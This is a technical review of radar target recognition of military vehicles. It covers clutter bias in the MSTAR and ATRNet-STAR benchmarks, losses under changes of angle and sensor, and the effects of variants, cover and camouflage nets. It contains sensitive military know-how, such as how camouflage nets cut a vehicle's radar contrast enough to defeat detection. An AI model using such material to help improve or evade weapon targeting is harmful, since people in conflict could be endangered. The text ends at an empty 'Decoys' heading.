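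Li and colleagues calculated the values from the network's scores rather than its accuracy, and filled hidden regions with faint noise instead of black. For A-ConvNet, the clutter's share was 36%, close to the figure in the worked example. Across all eight networks they tested, the share ranged from 27% to 50% and test accuracy from 93% to 98%. ConvNeXt-Tiny had both the largest clutter share and the highest accuracy, so choosing the network with the best MSTAR score would have meant choosing the one that depended most on the background.

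These shares have some of the same problem as masking. A vehicle surrounded by faint noise is also an unfamiliar image, so part of the share the formula assigns to clutter may come from the chip looking normal.

Li and colleagues then looked for the property of the clutter that the networks were using. One candidate was the signal-to-clutter ratio (SCR), which they defined as

SCR = 20 log₁₀(mean target pixel / mean clutter pixel)

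Each vehicle type in MSTAR has its own typical SCR, and the values are nearly the same in the training and test sets. To remove this clue, Li and colleagues drew a new ratio, SCR′, at random for each chip, for example from between 11 and 14 decibels, and multiplied every clutter pixel by

α = 10^((SCR − SCR′)/20)

If a chip has an SCR of 17 decibels and the value drawn is 11, α is 2 and the clutter becomes twice as bright. The vehicle's pixels don't change, and neither does the clutter's texture (the arrangement of its lighter and darker points).

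After this change the clutter's share fell, so the networks had been using the brightness ratio (SCR). The larger networks still relied heavily on clutter, which Li and colleagues attribute to its texture. However, the ratio also depends on the vehicle, since one with many right-angled corners reflects more power and has a higher ratio on any grass. The experiment may therefore have removed a real difference between vehicles along with the background clue.

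### Removing the vehicle and changing the scene

Shaya masks the training and test chips in the same way, so the test chips resemble those the network was trained on. The network, ConvNeXt-Small, learns from whatever remains visible, and its accuracy shows how much information about the vehicle type that part of the image contains. The mask is a square of fixed size, so its outline cannot reveal the vehicle's shape as a close-fitting mask could.

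Setting the central 96 × 96 pixels of each MSTAR chip to zero left only a frame of clutter 16 pixels wide, but the network still scored 73.3%, compared with 99.1% on whole chips and 10% for guessing. Masking a smaller square of 64 × 64 pixels gave 74.9%. The larger mask should have lowered the score far more if the network had relied mainly on the tips of shadows or on echoes that had bounced off the vehicle. A small network with no pretraining scored 61.8% with the 96-pixel mask and 39.9% when the frame was only 8 pixels wide.

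The average brightness of the clutter cannot explain these scores either. Shaya stretched the contrast of every chip to a common range, using only the visible pixels, so neither the vehicle's brightness nor the clutter's average brightness could affect the result. The network must have used something finer, such as the texture that Li and colleagues suspected.

On ATRNet-STAR's random split, the network classified 63.3% of chips correctly with the vehicle masked out, where guessing gives 2.5%. It got 87.3% with only the vehicle's square visible and 90.8% with the whole chip. The vehicles stand at varying places in the chip, so the mask's position might have revealed the vehicle type. Shaya checked this by training a network on the mask alone, and it reached only 5.2%. ATRNet-STAR has five scenes and was supposed to make it harder to identify vehicles from the background. Liu and colleagues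 had criticized MSTAR for its "pseudo-correlation between target and background".

That split contains near-copies, which show the same vehicle in the same place in another polarization, and these probably explain much of the 63.3%. A network given only the ground can learn to match each place to the vehicle that stood there. Adding scenes does not prevent this if every scene appears in both the training and test sets.

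The official scene-change test keeps the training and test scenes apart.

| Visible part | Held-back chips from the training scenes | New scenes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole chip | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Target only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

In familiar scenes, the network scored 75.6% from the background alone, and it scored two points higher with the vehicle and background together than with the vehicle alone. In new scenes, the background alone was nearly useless, and removing it raised the network's score by eight points. The gain from removing it was about eight points in the factory and the city, and four in the woodland. Shaya also found that SARATR-X, a network pretrained on radar images, relied on the background slightly more.

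When the background no longer indicates the vehicle type, it can cause errors because the network still uses it as evidence. As a simplified example, suppose a network adds up evidence from the vehicle and the ground. In the training scenes, the vehicle adds 2 points to the correct type's score and the ground adds 3, so the correct type leads by 5. In a new scene, the ground resembles the sandstone around another type, so it adds 3 points to that type's score instead. The vehicle still adds 2 points to the correct type's score, but the wrong type now leads by 1. The network would have identified the vehicle correctly in both scenes if it had ignored the ground.

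The harm can also begin during training. Once a network can predict most of the labels from the ground, it has few errors left from which to learn the vehicle's less obvious features. Shaya's target-only network was trained and tested without the ground, so the eight-point difference includes both effects.

Eight points is a small part of the drop in accuracy between the familiar and the new scenes, which was 74 points on whole chips and 64 on target-only chips. This comparison somewhat understates the background's role, because about two thirds of each "target only" square is still ground. The square is 80 pixels across, while the typical box around a vehicle measures 45 by 45. But new scenes also change the image of the vehicle itself. Buildings and trees can block part of the beam, and no treatment of the background will restore the parts of the vehicle that the beam doesn't reach. Echoes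 from tall objects can also fall on top of the vehicle's own.

### A paper that found no effect

*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022), a conference paper in the archive of Germany's Fraunhofer research organization, reports the opposite, that a network trained on MSTAR used only the target and none of the clutter. The paper relies on three methods for explaining a network's decisions. Grad-CAM produces a heatmap of the regions that most raise a vehicle type's score. LIME changes parts of an image and fits a simple model to the effect on the score. SHAP estimates Shapley values, which measure how much each small part of the image contributes to the score.

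This need not conflict with Shaya's result, which concerns the information that clutter contains, because one network can use information that another does not. Training also affects how much a network uses the background. Belloni and colleagues found that a network trained on randomly shifted chips focused on the vehicles, while one trained without the shifts seemed to rely more on the background for the 2S1, BRDM2, BTR70 and ZIL131.

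The conflict with Heiligers and Huizing is more direct. They also used Grad-CAM on MSTAR, and their heatmaps fell on clutter for six vehicle types. Differences in the networks, the training or how the heatmaps were read could explain the conflict. On a heatmap, a large, faint area of importance is easy to miss next to a small, bright one. Suppose that the target fills a tenth of the chip and contributes 45% of the score, while clutter fills eight tenths and contributes 36%. The average target pixel then counts ten times as much as the average clutter pixel, so the map shows a bright vehicle on a dark background even though clutter supplies more than a third of the score.

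"No role" is therefore a stronger claim than heatmaps can support. Changing the background and counting the errors is a better test, and the public MSTAR data allow a version of it with the eight Eglin T72s. *AConvNet pytorch* reports training A-ConvNet on a T72, a BMP2 and a BTR70 from Huntsville and a BRDM2 from Eglin. The 2,710 test chips showed five other T72s, four of them from Eglin. If the network had relied on the site, it would have classified those four as BRDM2s. It classified 99.4% of all the test chips correctly, so it made at most 16 errors on the 2,291 chips from Eglin.

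That network recognized T72s on ground where it had never seen one. But the result covers only the T72, the network had only four types to choose from, and Belloni and colleagues found no usable clue to the T72 in the clutter. The result might have been different for the BTR70, but the public data have no BTR70 from a second site. Peng and colleagues changed the background for all ten types, though only artificially, and A-ConvNet lost 48 points. The Fraunhofer paper's conclusion may hold for its own network, but we can't safely assume that it holds for networks trained on MSTAR in general.

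### Remedies

The simplest fix is to cut out the vehicle and discard the rest of the image. Judging by Heiligers and Huizing's 97.2%, this barely reduces accuracy, but it requires a good outline. Most of these experiments use SARbake, a set of outlines made by projecting a 3D computer model of each vehicle onto the image. Choosing the right model requires knowing the vehicle's type, which the system is supposed to identify.

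Peng and colleagues trained the network ResNet18 on vehicles cut out with SARbake, and used SARbake outlines again in the test. It scored 97.3%, and replacing the clutter didn't lower the score because the cutouts contained none. With outlines from an automatic method, the score on normal chips was 95.2%, but new clutter reduced it by 41 points. The automatic method had trouble finding the vehicle's edges against the new background, so the system still depended on clutter, but in the outlining step rather than in the classifier. Cutting close to the vehicle also removes the echoes that bounced off the ground.

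Another approach keeps the background but changes it so often during training that it stops being a useful clue. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on vehicles with other clutter pasted around them. Shaya reports that they found accuracy falls to between 50% and 60% when the clutter in the test chips is swapped. Peng and colleagues found even larger losses in six ordinary networks, which scored 96% to 98% on the original chips but lost 48 to 73 points when the vehicles were surrounded by real clutter from MSTAR's empty scenes.

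Some of that loss may come from brightness rather than unfamiliar ground. When Peng and colleagues kept the original clutter but made it 3 decibels brighter, multiplying each pixel by about 1.4, the same networks lost 35 to 73 points.

Peng and colleagues' remedy is a form of contrastive training, in which a network learns by comparing pairs of images. For each training chip, they make a copy with the same vehicle and shadow but with the clutter blanked out or replaced by random noise. The network is trained to classify both correctly. It is also penalized when its internal description of the copy differs from that of the original, and the penalty is largest for the features that changed most. This discourages features that depend on the clutter. The method needs SARbake outlines to make the copies, but the trained network doesn't need them.

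On MSTAR, the six networks now each lost less than 5 points of accuracy when real clutter was swapped in, and three lost less than 1. Accuracy on the original chips changed little, ranging from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 1.3. The clutter's share of the Shapley values fell from 24–44% to below 10%.

Most of this improvement seems to come from the varied backgrounds rather than the extra penalty. Without the penalty, ResNet18 did a little over 4 points worse on swapped clutter, whereas with ordinary training it had lost 57 points. The choice of replacement background matters more. Using both blank and noisy backgrounds beat using one of them alone by over 2 points and the other by over 37. Three of the six networks still lost 18 to 22 points when the clutter was 3 decibels brighter.

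All of these tests used only MSTAR data. The swapped clutter came from the same radar, and the test vehicles were the same individual vehicles as in training, standing in the open with their shadows intact. A real change of scene can also hide or distort the vehicle. Peng and colleagues did not test their method on ATRNet-STAR, which did not exist yet. Shaya leaves comparing such remedies under a scene change to later work, and the target-only score of 30.8% suggests that even a network that ignored most of the background would still misidentify most vehicles there.

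## When the viewing angle or the sensor changes

Even a classifier that ignored the background would have to handle changes in the vehicle's own radar image. Depression angle, azimuth, band, polarization and resolution each alter that image differently.

### Shadow and layover

When the radar looks down at 15 degrees, a vehicle 2.5 m high casts a shadow 9.3 m long, longer than the hull of a tank. At 45 degrees the shadow is only 2.5 m long.

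The top of the vehicle also appears too close to the radar. A radar sorts echoes by distance, and the roof is closer to an airborne radar than the ground beneath it is, so the processor draws the roof over the ground in front of the vehicle. Radar engineers call this layover. For a distant radar with depression angle δ, a point at ground position x and height h is at a distance of x cos δ − h sin δ, plus a constant. A point on the ground at x − h tan δ is equally far away, so the roof shifts towards the radar by h × tan δ.

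| Depression angle | Shadow of a 2.5 m vehicle | Layover of its roof |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15° | 9.3 m | 0.7 m |
| 30° | 4.3 m | 1.4 m |
| 45° | 2.5 m | 2.5 m |
| 60° | 1.4 m | 4.3 m |

Shadow length changes fastest at shallow viewing angles, and layover at steep ones. The two-degree difference between MSTAR's standard training and test images changes the length of this vehicle's shadow by 1.2 m but shifts the roof's position in the image by only 9 cm.

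The same geometry applies to trees and buildings. At 15 degrees, a tree 10 m high hides the ground for 37 m behind it, but its crown shifts less than 3 m towards the radar in the image. At 60 degrees, the tree hides only 6 m of ground, but its crown shifts 17 m and can overlap a vehicle parked in front of it. Liu and colleagues show both effects in ATRNet-STAR, where the shadows of tall objects obscure some vehicles in the factory, and trees add their own echoes in the woodland.

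Steep angles also reduce detail. The radar's range resolution, c/(2B), applies along the line of sight. The resolution on the ground is c/(2B cos δ), which is 4% coarser at 15 degrees and twice as coarse at 60. Projecting the image onto the ground restores a vehicle's proportions but not the lost detail. It doesn't undo layover either, because the projection treats every echo as if it came from ground level.

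### Turning the vehicle

A flat panel reflects radar waves like a mirror. If the panel has length L and the wavelength is λ, its reflection back to the radar drops to zero once the panel turns about λ/(2L) radians away from facing the radar squarely. For a panel 3 m long and MSTAR's 3 cm wavelength, that is 0.3 degrees. A corner where three surfaces meet, like the one in the M35's cargo bed, stays bright over tens of degrees. So as a vehicle turns, some of its bright points flash briefly and others persist, until a different set of surfaces faces the radar.

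Points that share a resolution cell also interfere. Two equally bright points 0.3 m apart across the line of sight can go from reinforcing each other to cancelling out when the vehicle turns by λ/(4 × 0.3) radians, or 1.5 degrees. The average azimuth step in MSTAR is about that size. This sensitivity to angle is why the 1993 Lincoln Laboratory system needed so many reference images of each type.

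### Band, polarization and resolution

Changing the radar band changes which surfaces look smooth. By a common rule of thumb, a surface acts as a mirror if its bumps are lower than λ/(8 sin δ). At 15 degrees, the limit is 1.5 cm for MSTAR's radar and 1 cm for a Ku-band radar with a 2 cm wavelength. Ground with 1.2 cm bumps would therefore look dark in MSTAR images and brighter in the Ku-band images.

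Polarization is the direction in which the wave's electric field vibrates. An upright right-angled corner reflects a horizontal wave without changing its polarization, while a tilted corner or a tangle of branches turns part of it vertical. In an image made only from the vertical part, the upright corners look dim and the tilted ones remain visible.

Resolution depends on bandwidth. A radar needs 150 MHz for 1 m, 500 MHz for 0.3 m and 1 GHz for 0.15 m. A tank hull of 7 by 3.5 m covers about 1,100 cells at 0.15 m, 270 at 0.3 m and 25 at 1 m. At 1 m, several bright points merge into one, which helps explain why Novak and colleagues' template classifier lost half its accuracy when resolution went from 0.3 m to 1 m. Software can make a fine image coarser by discarding bandwidth, but it can't recover detail the radar didn't record.

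### Larger changes of depression angle in MSTAR

To test a larger angle change on MSTAR, researchers usually train a network on images of the 2S1, BRDM2, T72 and ZSU23/4 taken at 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 30. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) used 1,195 training chips and 1,151 test chips, with the same four individual vehicles in both sets. VGG16, an older network designed for photographs, classified 96.4% of the test chips correctly. The paper's method, which discourages a network from relying on the background, classified 98.4% correctly, or 24 more chips.

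Inkawhich (2025), in *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, also tested this 13-degree change at the US Air Force Research Laboratory. After training on labelled MSTAR chips, SARATR-X scored 99.6% on the standard test and 94.1% on the 13-degree change, a drop of only 5.5 points.

That comparison makes results on the larger test look better than they are, because it has only four types to tell apart. Inkawhich also tried a network trained only on photographs, labelling each test chip by its most similar training chip. That network scored 48.6% on the standard test and 57.7% on the supposedly harder one, probably because the harder test has fewer types. The four are also very different vehicles: a howitzer, a scout car, a tank and an anti-aircraft gun. The 76% average that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found at 45 degrees is a poor score for a choice among three types, where guessing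 gives 33%.

### Depression angle with a fixed amount of data

ATRNet-STAR allows a stricter test because it has all 40 vehicle types at four depression angles. Shaya trained ConvNeXt-Small three times on each of the 14 possible combinations of one, two or three angles, and tested it at every angle left out. Each run used 230 chips per type, divided equally among the chosen angles, so the training set was the same size regardless of the number of angles.

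Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Random guessing would score 2.5%. The losses are uneven, as the results for networks trained at a single angle show. The figures in brackets are for held-back chips from the training angle.

| Trained at | Tested at 15° | 30° | 45° | 60° |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15° | (88.0%) | 54.6% | 41.0% | 22.4% |
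| 30° | 58.5% | (87.8%) | 71.0% | 30.0% |
| 45° | 47.4% | 71.9% | (89.2%) | 41.6% |
| 60° | 29.7% | 38.7% | 49.8% | (82.8%) |

A step from 30 to 45 degrees lowered the score by 17 points, while a step from 45 to 60 lowered it by 48. The size of the gap is therefore a poor predictor of the loss unless one also knows which angles it spans. Shaya suggests that shadow length, layover and the strongest scattering points all change fastest at the steep end, but did not test this. The geometry supports this for layover but contradicts it for shadows. Loss of ground resolution may also matter. It is greatest between 45 and 60 degrees, and even the network trained at 60 degrees did worst at that angle.

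Training at more angles didn't raise scores when each added angle meant fewer chips from the others. With the nearest training angle 15 degrees from the test angle, networks averaged 57.9% with one training angle, 57.5% with two and 56.3% with three. In the test at 45 degrees, training at 30 degrees alone gave 71.0%. Replacing half of those chips with chips from 60 degrees gave 71.3%, so the new chips were about as useful as the ones they replaced. Replacing half with chips from 15 degrees instead lowered the score to 63.9%.

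This result applies to a small, fixed amount of training data, and Shaya says that more angles might help if each came with plenty of data. An extra flight usually adds images as well as an angle. The experiment also used one network and only the brightness of the images, and couldn't measure gaps smaller than 15 degrees. Training and testing used the same individual vehicles in the same scenes, so accuracy could fall further when both the angle and the place are new.

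More data at one angle helps with nearby angles but apparently not with distant ones. Liu and colleagues trained their ConvNeXt on all the 15-degree chips, about 560 per type, and it scored 63.2% at 30 degrees, 45.1% at 45 and 21.3% at 60. Shaya's network, trained on 230 chips per type, scored nine points lower at 30 degrees, four points lower at 45 and one point higher at 60. The comparison is approximate because the training also differed.

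A fielded radar's depression angle is always known, so Shaya proposes that the system compare it with the nearest angle in its reference data and pass the image to a human analyst when the difference is large.

### Comparing angle, band and polarization

ATRNet-STAR's official tests change one condition at a time. In the azimuth test, models train on views from 0 to 60 degrees and are tested on the rest of the circle. In the depression test, they train at 15 degrees and are tested at the three steeper angles. The band test uses X band for training and Ku band for testing. The polarization test uses horizontal transmission and reception for training and the other three combinations for testing.

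Inkawhich reports newer results on the same tests, using DINOv2, a network pretrained on unlabelled photographs. He continued this unlabelled training on about 110,000 radar images, none of them from ATRNet-STAR. For a second version, he added the 68,091 training chips of ATRNet-STAR's random split, again without labels. To adapt each version to each test, he trained only a small set of added weights on the labelled training chips. The table gives the percentages correct, and Inkawhich's figures are averages over vehicle types.

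| Change between training and test | ConvNeXt | SARATR-X | DINOv2, new to ATRNet-STAR | DINOv2, had seen unlabelled ATRNet-STAR chips |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (random split) | 96.0 | 96.4 | 98.2 | 99.4 |
| Band | 88.4 | 89.2 | 94.0 | 97.6 |
| Polarization | 83.1 | 84.6 | 84.5 | 95.5 |
| Depression angle | 43.1 | 39.9 | 44.1 | 63.8 |
| Azimuth | 21.1 | 26.4 | 36.6 | 66.0 |

ConvNeXt's accuracy fell 8 points when the band changed, 13 when the polarization changed, 53 when the depression angle changed and 75 when the azimuth changed. The azimuth loss is about as large as the 80 points it lost on new scenes. Smaller training sets explain only part of these losses. The random split has 68,091 training chips, compared with 24,361 for the polarization test and 18,636 for the azimuth test. But ConvNeXt got 83% right in the polarization test, so a training set of roughly that size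 can be enough for good accuracy when the angles match.

Liu and colleagues conclude that imaging angle matters more than band or polarization, and say they have found no good method for handling large changes of angle. Their ranking is convincing, but the small losses they report for band and polarization are probably too optimistic. The drone carried antennas for both bands, and the band test has nearly equal numbers of X-band and Ku-band chips from the same scenes. Most test chips may therefore have near-copies in training, as almost all do in the polarization test. A customer who buys a Ku-band radar will use it in new places, where the targets won't have near-copies in training.

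The azimuth result needs caution for a different reason. Outside the city, ATRNet-STAR samples azimuth every 30 degrees, so the 60-degree training range contains only about two directions for each vehicle. All ten networks did best on views between 300 and 360 degrees, where ConvNeXt scored 36.6%, and worst on views between 240 and 300 degrees, where it scored 10.6%. The best range borders the training views. If azimuth is measured from the vehicle's nose or tail, that range is also their mirror image, and most vehicles are nearly symmetrical.

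An army can avoid this problem for a vehicle it owns by imaging it from all sides, as MSTAR's makers did, but not for a foreign vehicle that satellites have imaged from only a few directions. The flight log gives the depression angle but not the direction an unknown vehicle faces, so the system has to estimate that direction from the image.

The network that scores best on the random split may not score best at new angles. ViT, a network that divides the image into patches and compares them, scored lowest of the ten on the random split (76.4%) but highest on the azimuth test (29.0%). Two networks that use each pixel's phase did poorly when the angle or sensor changed. One of them, LDSF, scored 88.2% on the random split but 60.9% on the band test and 55.1% on the polarization test. Liu and colleagues think this is because such changes affect phase more than brightness.

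The losses rank in the same order for networks that also have to locate the vehicle. On a score that combines locating and identifying it, SARATR-X got 95.5 on the random split, but 87.5 when the band changed, 75.3 for polarization, 33.3 for depression angle and 22.9 for azimuth.

### When the model has already seen the test images

In Inkawhich's results, training DINOv2 on unlabelled ATRNet-STAR images raised its accuracy by 20 points on the depression test and 29 on the azimuth test. Those images include many of the test images. They came from the random split's training set, which covers every angle and sensor setting and leaves out only 29,284 chips. The azimuth test has 78,739 chips, so at least 49,455 of them must have been used in training, though without their labels.

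Inkawhich acknowledges this and argues that the test is still legitimate if it represents a system that is allowed to adapt to unlabelled images before classifying them. Armed forces could do this by flying over an area first, adapting the network to the new images and only then using it to classify them. The 66% is relevant to that procedure, but the 36.6% is the better guide to performance on a first flight under new conditions.

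Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *XuanJian-DINOSAR*, also pretrained a DINOv2 model on radar images and tested it on ATRNet-STAR's changes of angle, band and polarization, but they are less clear about the overlap. They write that they kept test images out of the pretraining, but their list of pretraining data includes all 68,091 chips from the random split's training set, so the same overlap applies.

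### Errors in processing the image

Some accuracy is lost after the radar has recorded its echoes. Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) shifted targets by up to 10 pixels from the centre of the chip, and accuracy fell from 98.1% to 62.5%. In an MSTAR chip, 10 pixels is about 2 m, less than a third of a tank hull's length. Re-centring the targets restored most of the lost accuracy.

Such shifts are likely in the field because no one centres the vehicle by hand, and a bright fence post or a half-hidden vehicle can move the chip off centre. A classifier that works pixel by pixel then compares bright points with grass in its reference images.

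This weakness is much easier to fix than sensitivity to viewing angle, because shifting an image doesn't alter the vehicle's echoes. Developers can re-centre the chip or include shifted copies in training. ATRNet-STAR's chips have random offsets in both the training and test sets, and networks still score above 95% on its random split.

Focusing errors do more damage to the image itself. The processor needs the aircraft's path to within a small fraction of a wavelength. If the aircraft drifts a quarter of a wavelength (8 mm for MSTAR's radar) towards the target, the round trip shortens by half a wavelength and the echo's phase reverses. Uncorrected drift smears each bright point along the flight path. Liu and colleagues' drone recorded its position and motion with satellite navigation and inertial sensors so that the processor could correct for drift.

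Brightness scaling also varies between processors. ATRNet-STAR's standard images use a nonlinear scale to compress the radar's wide range of values into 256 grey levels. A network trained on one scale may misclassify images that use another, even if the echoes were identical.

### From one radar to another

A new radar can change the band, resolution, viewing geometry and processing at once. Zhou and colleagues list working with different sensors as a basic requirement for a recognition system, but tests of this are still much rarer than tests on a single radar's images.

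In *General Feature Extraction In SAR Target Classification*, Muzeau, Frontera-Pons and colleagues (2025) trained a network on 199,040 unlabelled image patches from SETHI, an airborne radar of the French aerospace laboratory ONERA. The patches came from X-band and L-band images (L-band has a much longer wavelength), with resolutions of 0.2 m and 1 m. The network learned to give similar descriptions to different versions of the same patch, including coarser versions made by removing part of the bandwidth.

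They then used the network on MSTAR without further training. It turned each chip into a list of numbers, and a simple classifier compared that list with the lists for a few labelled MSTAR chips. The classifier got 74% right with one labelled chip per class, 95.9% with ten, and 99.1% with a hundred. A conventional network trained from scratch on the same ten chips per class got 52.2%.

So a description of vehicles learned with one radar can be useful with another. But the classifier learned what each type looks like from labelled MSTAR images. The few labelled chips showed the same individual vehicles as the test chips, and could share their background. The test also had only seven vehicle types plus Slicy, MSTAR's geometric test object, which supplied nearly three in ten of the test images and formed a cluster of its own. The 95.9% result therefore indicates how few labels a new radar might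 need under favourable conditions, but not how a classifier trained on SETHI's vehicles would do with no labels from the new radar.

Work on finding vehicles in larger scenes also assumes some new labels are available. *SED-FOD* (2026) reports marked differences in both background clutter and vehicle echoes between images from FARAD and MiniSAR, two airborne radars from Sandia National Laboratories. Because a detector trained on one sensor can perform much worse on another, the paper proposes adapting it with a small number of labelled images from the new radar.

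A cleaner experiment would image the same vehicles with two radars at the same time, so that only the sensor differed. Alongside their drone flights, Liu and colleagues collected a small number of satellite images of the same vehicles in the same scenes. Their published benchmark does not yet test whether a system trained on images from one platform works on images from the other.

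## When the target is modified, hidden or imitated

A vehicle's own appearance also changes in the field. Crews add fuel barrels and armour, turn turrets, park under trees and hang nets, and armies put out decoys. Wise and colleagues' published inventory gives each vehicle's condition, so it shows which of these changes the public MSTAR release covers.

| Change | Vehicles in the public release | Chips |
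| --- | --- | --- |
| Another vehicle of the same type | 3 BMP2s and 11 T72s | 7,979 |
| Another version of the type | 8 of the T72s | 5,421 |
| Fuel barrels | 5 of the T72s and the only T62 | 3,289 |
| Reactive armour | 1 T72 | 572 |
| Turned turret, open hatch or other moved parts | 1 T72, 1 ZSU23/4, 1 BRDM2 | 743 |
| Partial cover by trees, walls or earth | none listed | 0 |
| Camouflage | none listed | 0 |
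| Decoys | none listed | 0 |

The rows overlap because half of the eight T72s of other versions also carry fuel barrels. If a classifier does worse on those four, either the version or the barrels could be the cause. The chips of targets with moved parts exist only at depression angles of 30 and 45 degrees, so Wise and colleagues left them out of their ready-made tests, which use 15 to 17 degrees.

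### Another vehicle of the same type

Fuel barrels add large metal cylinders to the back of a tank, and reactive armour adds rows of boxes with right-angled edges. Both create new bright points in a radar image. Worrell, Parker and Bryant found in the 1990s that images of some vehicle types varied so much from one vehicle to another that recognition became difficult.

In *Increasing the Discrimination of SAR Recognition Models* (2001), Bhanu and Jones stored the pattern of bright points from one T72 and one BMP2, then tested their software on two other vehicles of each type. It picked the right type 95.2% of the time. When they added the BTR70 and the ZSU23/4 as possible answers, the score fell to 92.3%. Giving less weight to patterns that several types share raised it to 94.2%. These scores are slightly inflated because Bhanu and Jones chose the settings that worked best on the test chips.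 In one run that allowed the answer "unknown", the software left a quarter of the T72 chips unidentified.

Neural networks score higher. *SAR target recognition with variants based on convolutional neural network* reports 98.8% accuracy on ten target types when the test set includes variants and 99.4% when it doesn't. But only the BMP2 and T72 have variants in the public data, so an average over all ten types understates any loss on those two.

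A-ConvNet scored 99.4% on five unfamiliar T72s, but every chip in that test shows a T72, so a network that labeled everything a T72 would score 100%. A fair test would also include unfamiliar vehicles of the other types, to measure how often the network mislabels them as T72s.

Researchers still depend on the same two types to test variants. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025), for example, uses the BMP2 and T72. The published losses from variants are only a few points, far smaller than those from a new scene or a large change of angle, but they may not hold for the other eight types.

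### Turned turrets and open hatches

When a turret turns, its bright points move with it, while those on the hull should stay where they are. *Recognizing articulated objects in SAR images* (Jones and Bhanu, 2001) compares the 40 brightest points on a T72 and a ZSU23/4 before and after each turret turned by 45 degrees. On average, 16.5% of the points stayed in the same pixel and 56.5% stayed within one pixel. In simulated images of other turret positions, 48% stayed in the same pixel.

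Some of the matches in the real images must be coincidences. MSTAR pixels are about 0.2 m across, so a tank hull of 7 by 3.5 m covers about 600 of them. If two sets of 40 points fell on those pixels at random, about 7% would match exactly and about 45% would have a counterpart within one pixel, so the 56.5% is less impressive than it looks. But the matched points were closer in brightness than the unmatched ones, which suggests that many of the matches were real.

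Enough bright points remained for Jones and Bhanu's software to tell the two vehicles apart every time. It compares the spacing of every pair of points with stored spacings, and each match counts as a vote for a vehicle type and direction. The test was easy because there were only two types to choose from and the individual vehicles were the same before and after. The software also identified every BRDM2, a type it had no model for, as a T72 until Jones and Bhanu set a minimum number of votes.

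Bhanu and Jones consider differences between vehicles of one type a harder problem than a turned turret. That makes sense, because turning the turret leaves the hull unchanged. A neural network's results on the same chips would be harder to interpret, because Wise and colleagues list the chips with moved parts under different scenes from the ordinary chips of those vehicles, so the ground changes along with the turret.

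### Trees, walls and earth

Partial cover is harder to study because few radar images of it are public. Bhanu and Jones had none in 2001, so they simulated it by deleting a vehicle's bright points one after another, starting from one side. A common method today is to set a block of pixels to zero.

A network can pass such a test by using the background instead of recognizing what is left of the vehicle, as Shaya's background-only score of 73.3% on MSTAR shows. To rule this out, a tester would also have to remove the background clue.

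Blank pixels also leave out the echoes that real cover adds. A tree weakens the vehicle's echoes, and its branches and trunk send back echoes of their own. An earth bank hides the lower hull and reflects the beam from its slope.

Suppose a vehicle has 40 bright points and loses half of them. If the pixels are simply blanked, the 20 remaining points all belong to the vehicle. If a tree hides them and adds 20 equally bright points of its own, half of the software's 40 points are wrong. Software that compares pairs of points, like Jones and Bhanu's, starts with 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 correct pairs. Only 190 survive in either case, but the image with the tree also contains 590 misleading pairs, some of which may match another vehicle type by chance.

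*Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023), which introduced HDANet, takes a step towards this. The method assumes that a change of conditions alters a few of a vehicle's points and leaves its overall structure intact. During training, some pixels are replaced with random values so that the network doesn't rely on any single one. But random pixels imitate a tree poorly, because a tree's echoes cluster in one place. HDANet's result on ATRNet-STAR's new scenes can't be used to isolate the effect of cover, because the ground there was new too.

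In optical images, the arrangement of the cover matters as well as the amount. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) tested networks trained on captioned images by adding artificial cover to pictures of military vehicles. With about 80% of the image covered, one network lost 21.6 percentage points when the cover was solid bars and 60.2 points when it was scattered like rain. Bars leave whole strips of the vehicle visible, while scattered cover breaks up every part. Leaves and netting are probably closer to the scattered kind, so a test with one solid block could make a network look much more robust than it would be in a wood.

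### Nets and absorbing materials

Camouflage nets designed against radar contain conducting fibres or coatings. These scatter part of the wave away from the radar and turn another part into heat. The rest passes through to the vehicle, and the net weakens its echo again on the way out. Absorbing materials on the vehicle's surface also reduce the echo. One kind is a layer a quarter of a wavelength thick, so the reflections from its front and back emerge half a cycle apart and cancel. It works best near its design frequency.

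*A Multispectral Camouflage Net Evaluation Capability*, from Belgium's military academy, reports measurements of three nets between 9 and 11 GHz, a range that includes MSTAR's radar frequency. As the testers rotated a net, its average transmission loss varied from 3.3 decibels, which lets nearly half the power through, to 14.7 decibels, which lets through only 3%. A net's effect can therefore depend heavily on its orientation.

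Suppose a vehicle has a signal-to-clutter ratio of 13 decibels, meaning it returns 20 times as much power as the same area of ground. A net that weakens the radar signal by 5 decibels on the way in and 5 on the way out removes 10 decibels in total, or nine tenths of the vehicle's echo. The vehicle then returns twice as much power as the ground, so the ratio falls to 3 decibels.

This could defeat a prescreener that looks for unusually bright pixels. In simple speckle, the standard deviation of the amplitude is about 0.52 times the mean, so an average vehicle pixel would be 6.6 standard deviations above the ground's mean amplitude without the net, but only 0.8 with it. The vehicle's brightest points might still stand out, but the classifier would have fewer of them to use.

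The example assumes that the net reflects nothing. If the net returned as much power as the ground, the total would be three times the ground's, or 4.8 decibels above it. That would make the vehicle slightly easier to detect but no easier to identify, because the extra echo comes from the net. The vehicle still casts a shadow, because little of the beam reaches the ground behind it, but a net on poles changes the shadow's outline.

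Engineers can measure such effects on real vehicles. *Near-field SAR for signature and camouflage evaluation in realistic backgrounds* describes a radar that moves along a 5.4 m rail about 100 m from a vehicle and produces images with the same 0.3 m resolution as MSTAR's. It can image the vehicle from the same positions before and after a crew adds camouflage. Jersblad and Larsson (2015), in *Camouflage effectiveness of static nets in SAR images*, judge nets by the contrast they leave between target and background. That is a reasonable measure of hiding, but two nets that leave the same contrast could affect a classifier differently. Running a classifier on the rail radar's before-and-after images would measure the effect directly.

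In March 2026, Air Force Times published a rough field estimate for drones with cameras. It quoted Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, as saying that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are all camouflaged. He gave no counts and didn't explain what qualified as a capture, so the figure can't be compared with a benchmark score. But his company builds semi-autonomous drones, so he has little reason to understate how well they work. He considered automatic targeting effective in large offensives, where vehicles are out in the open.

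### Decoys

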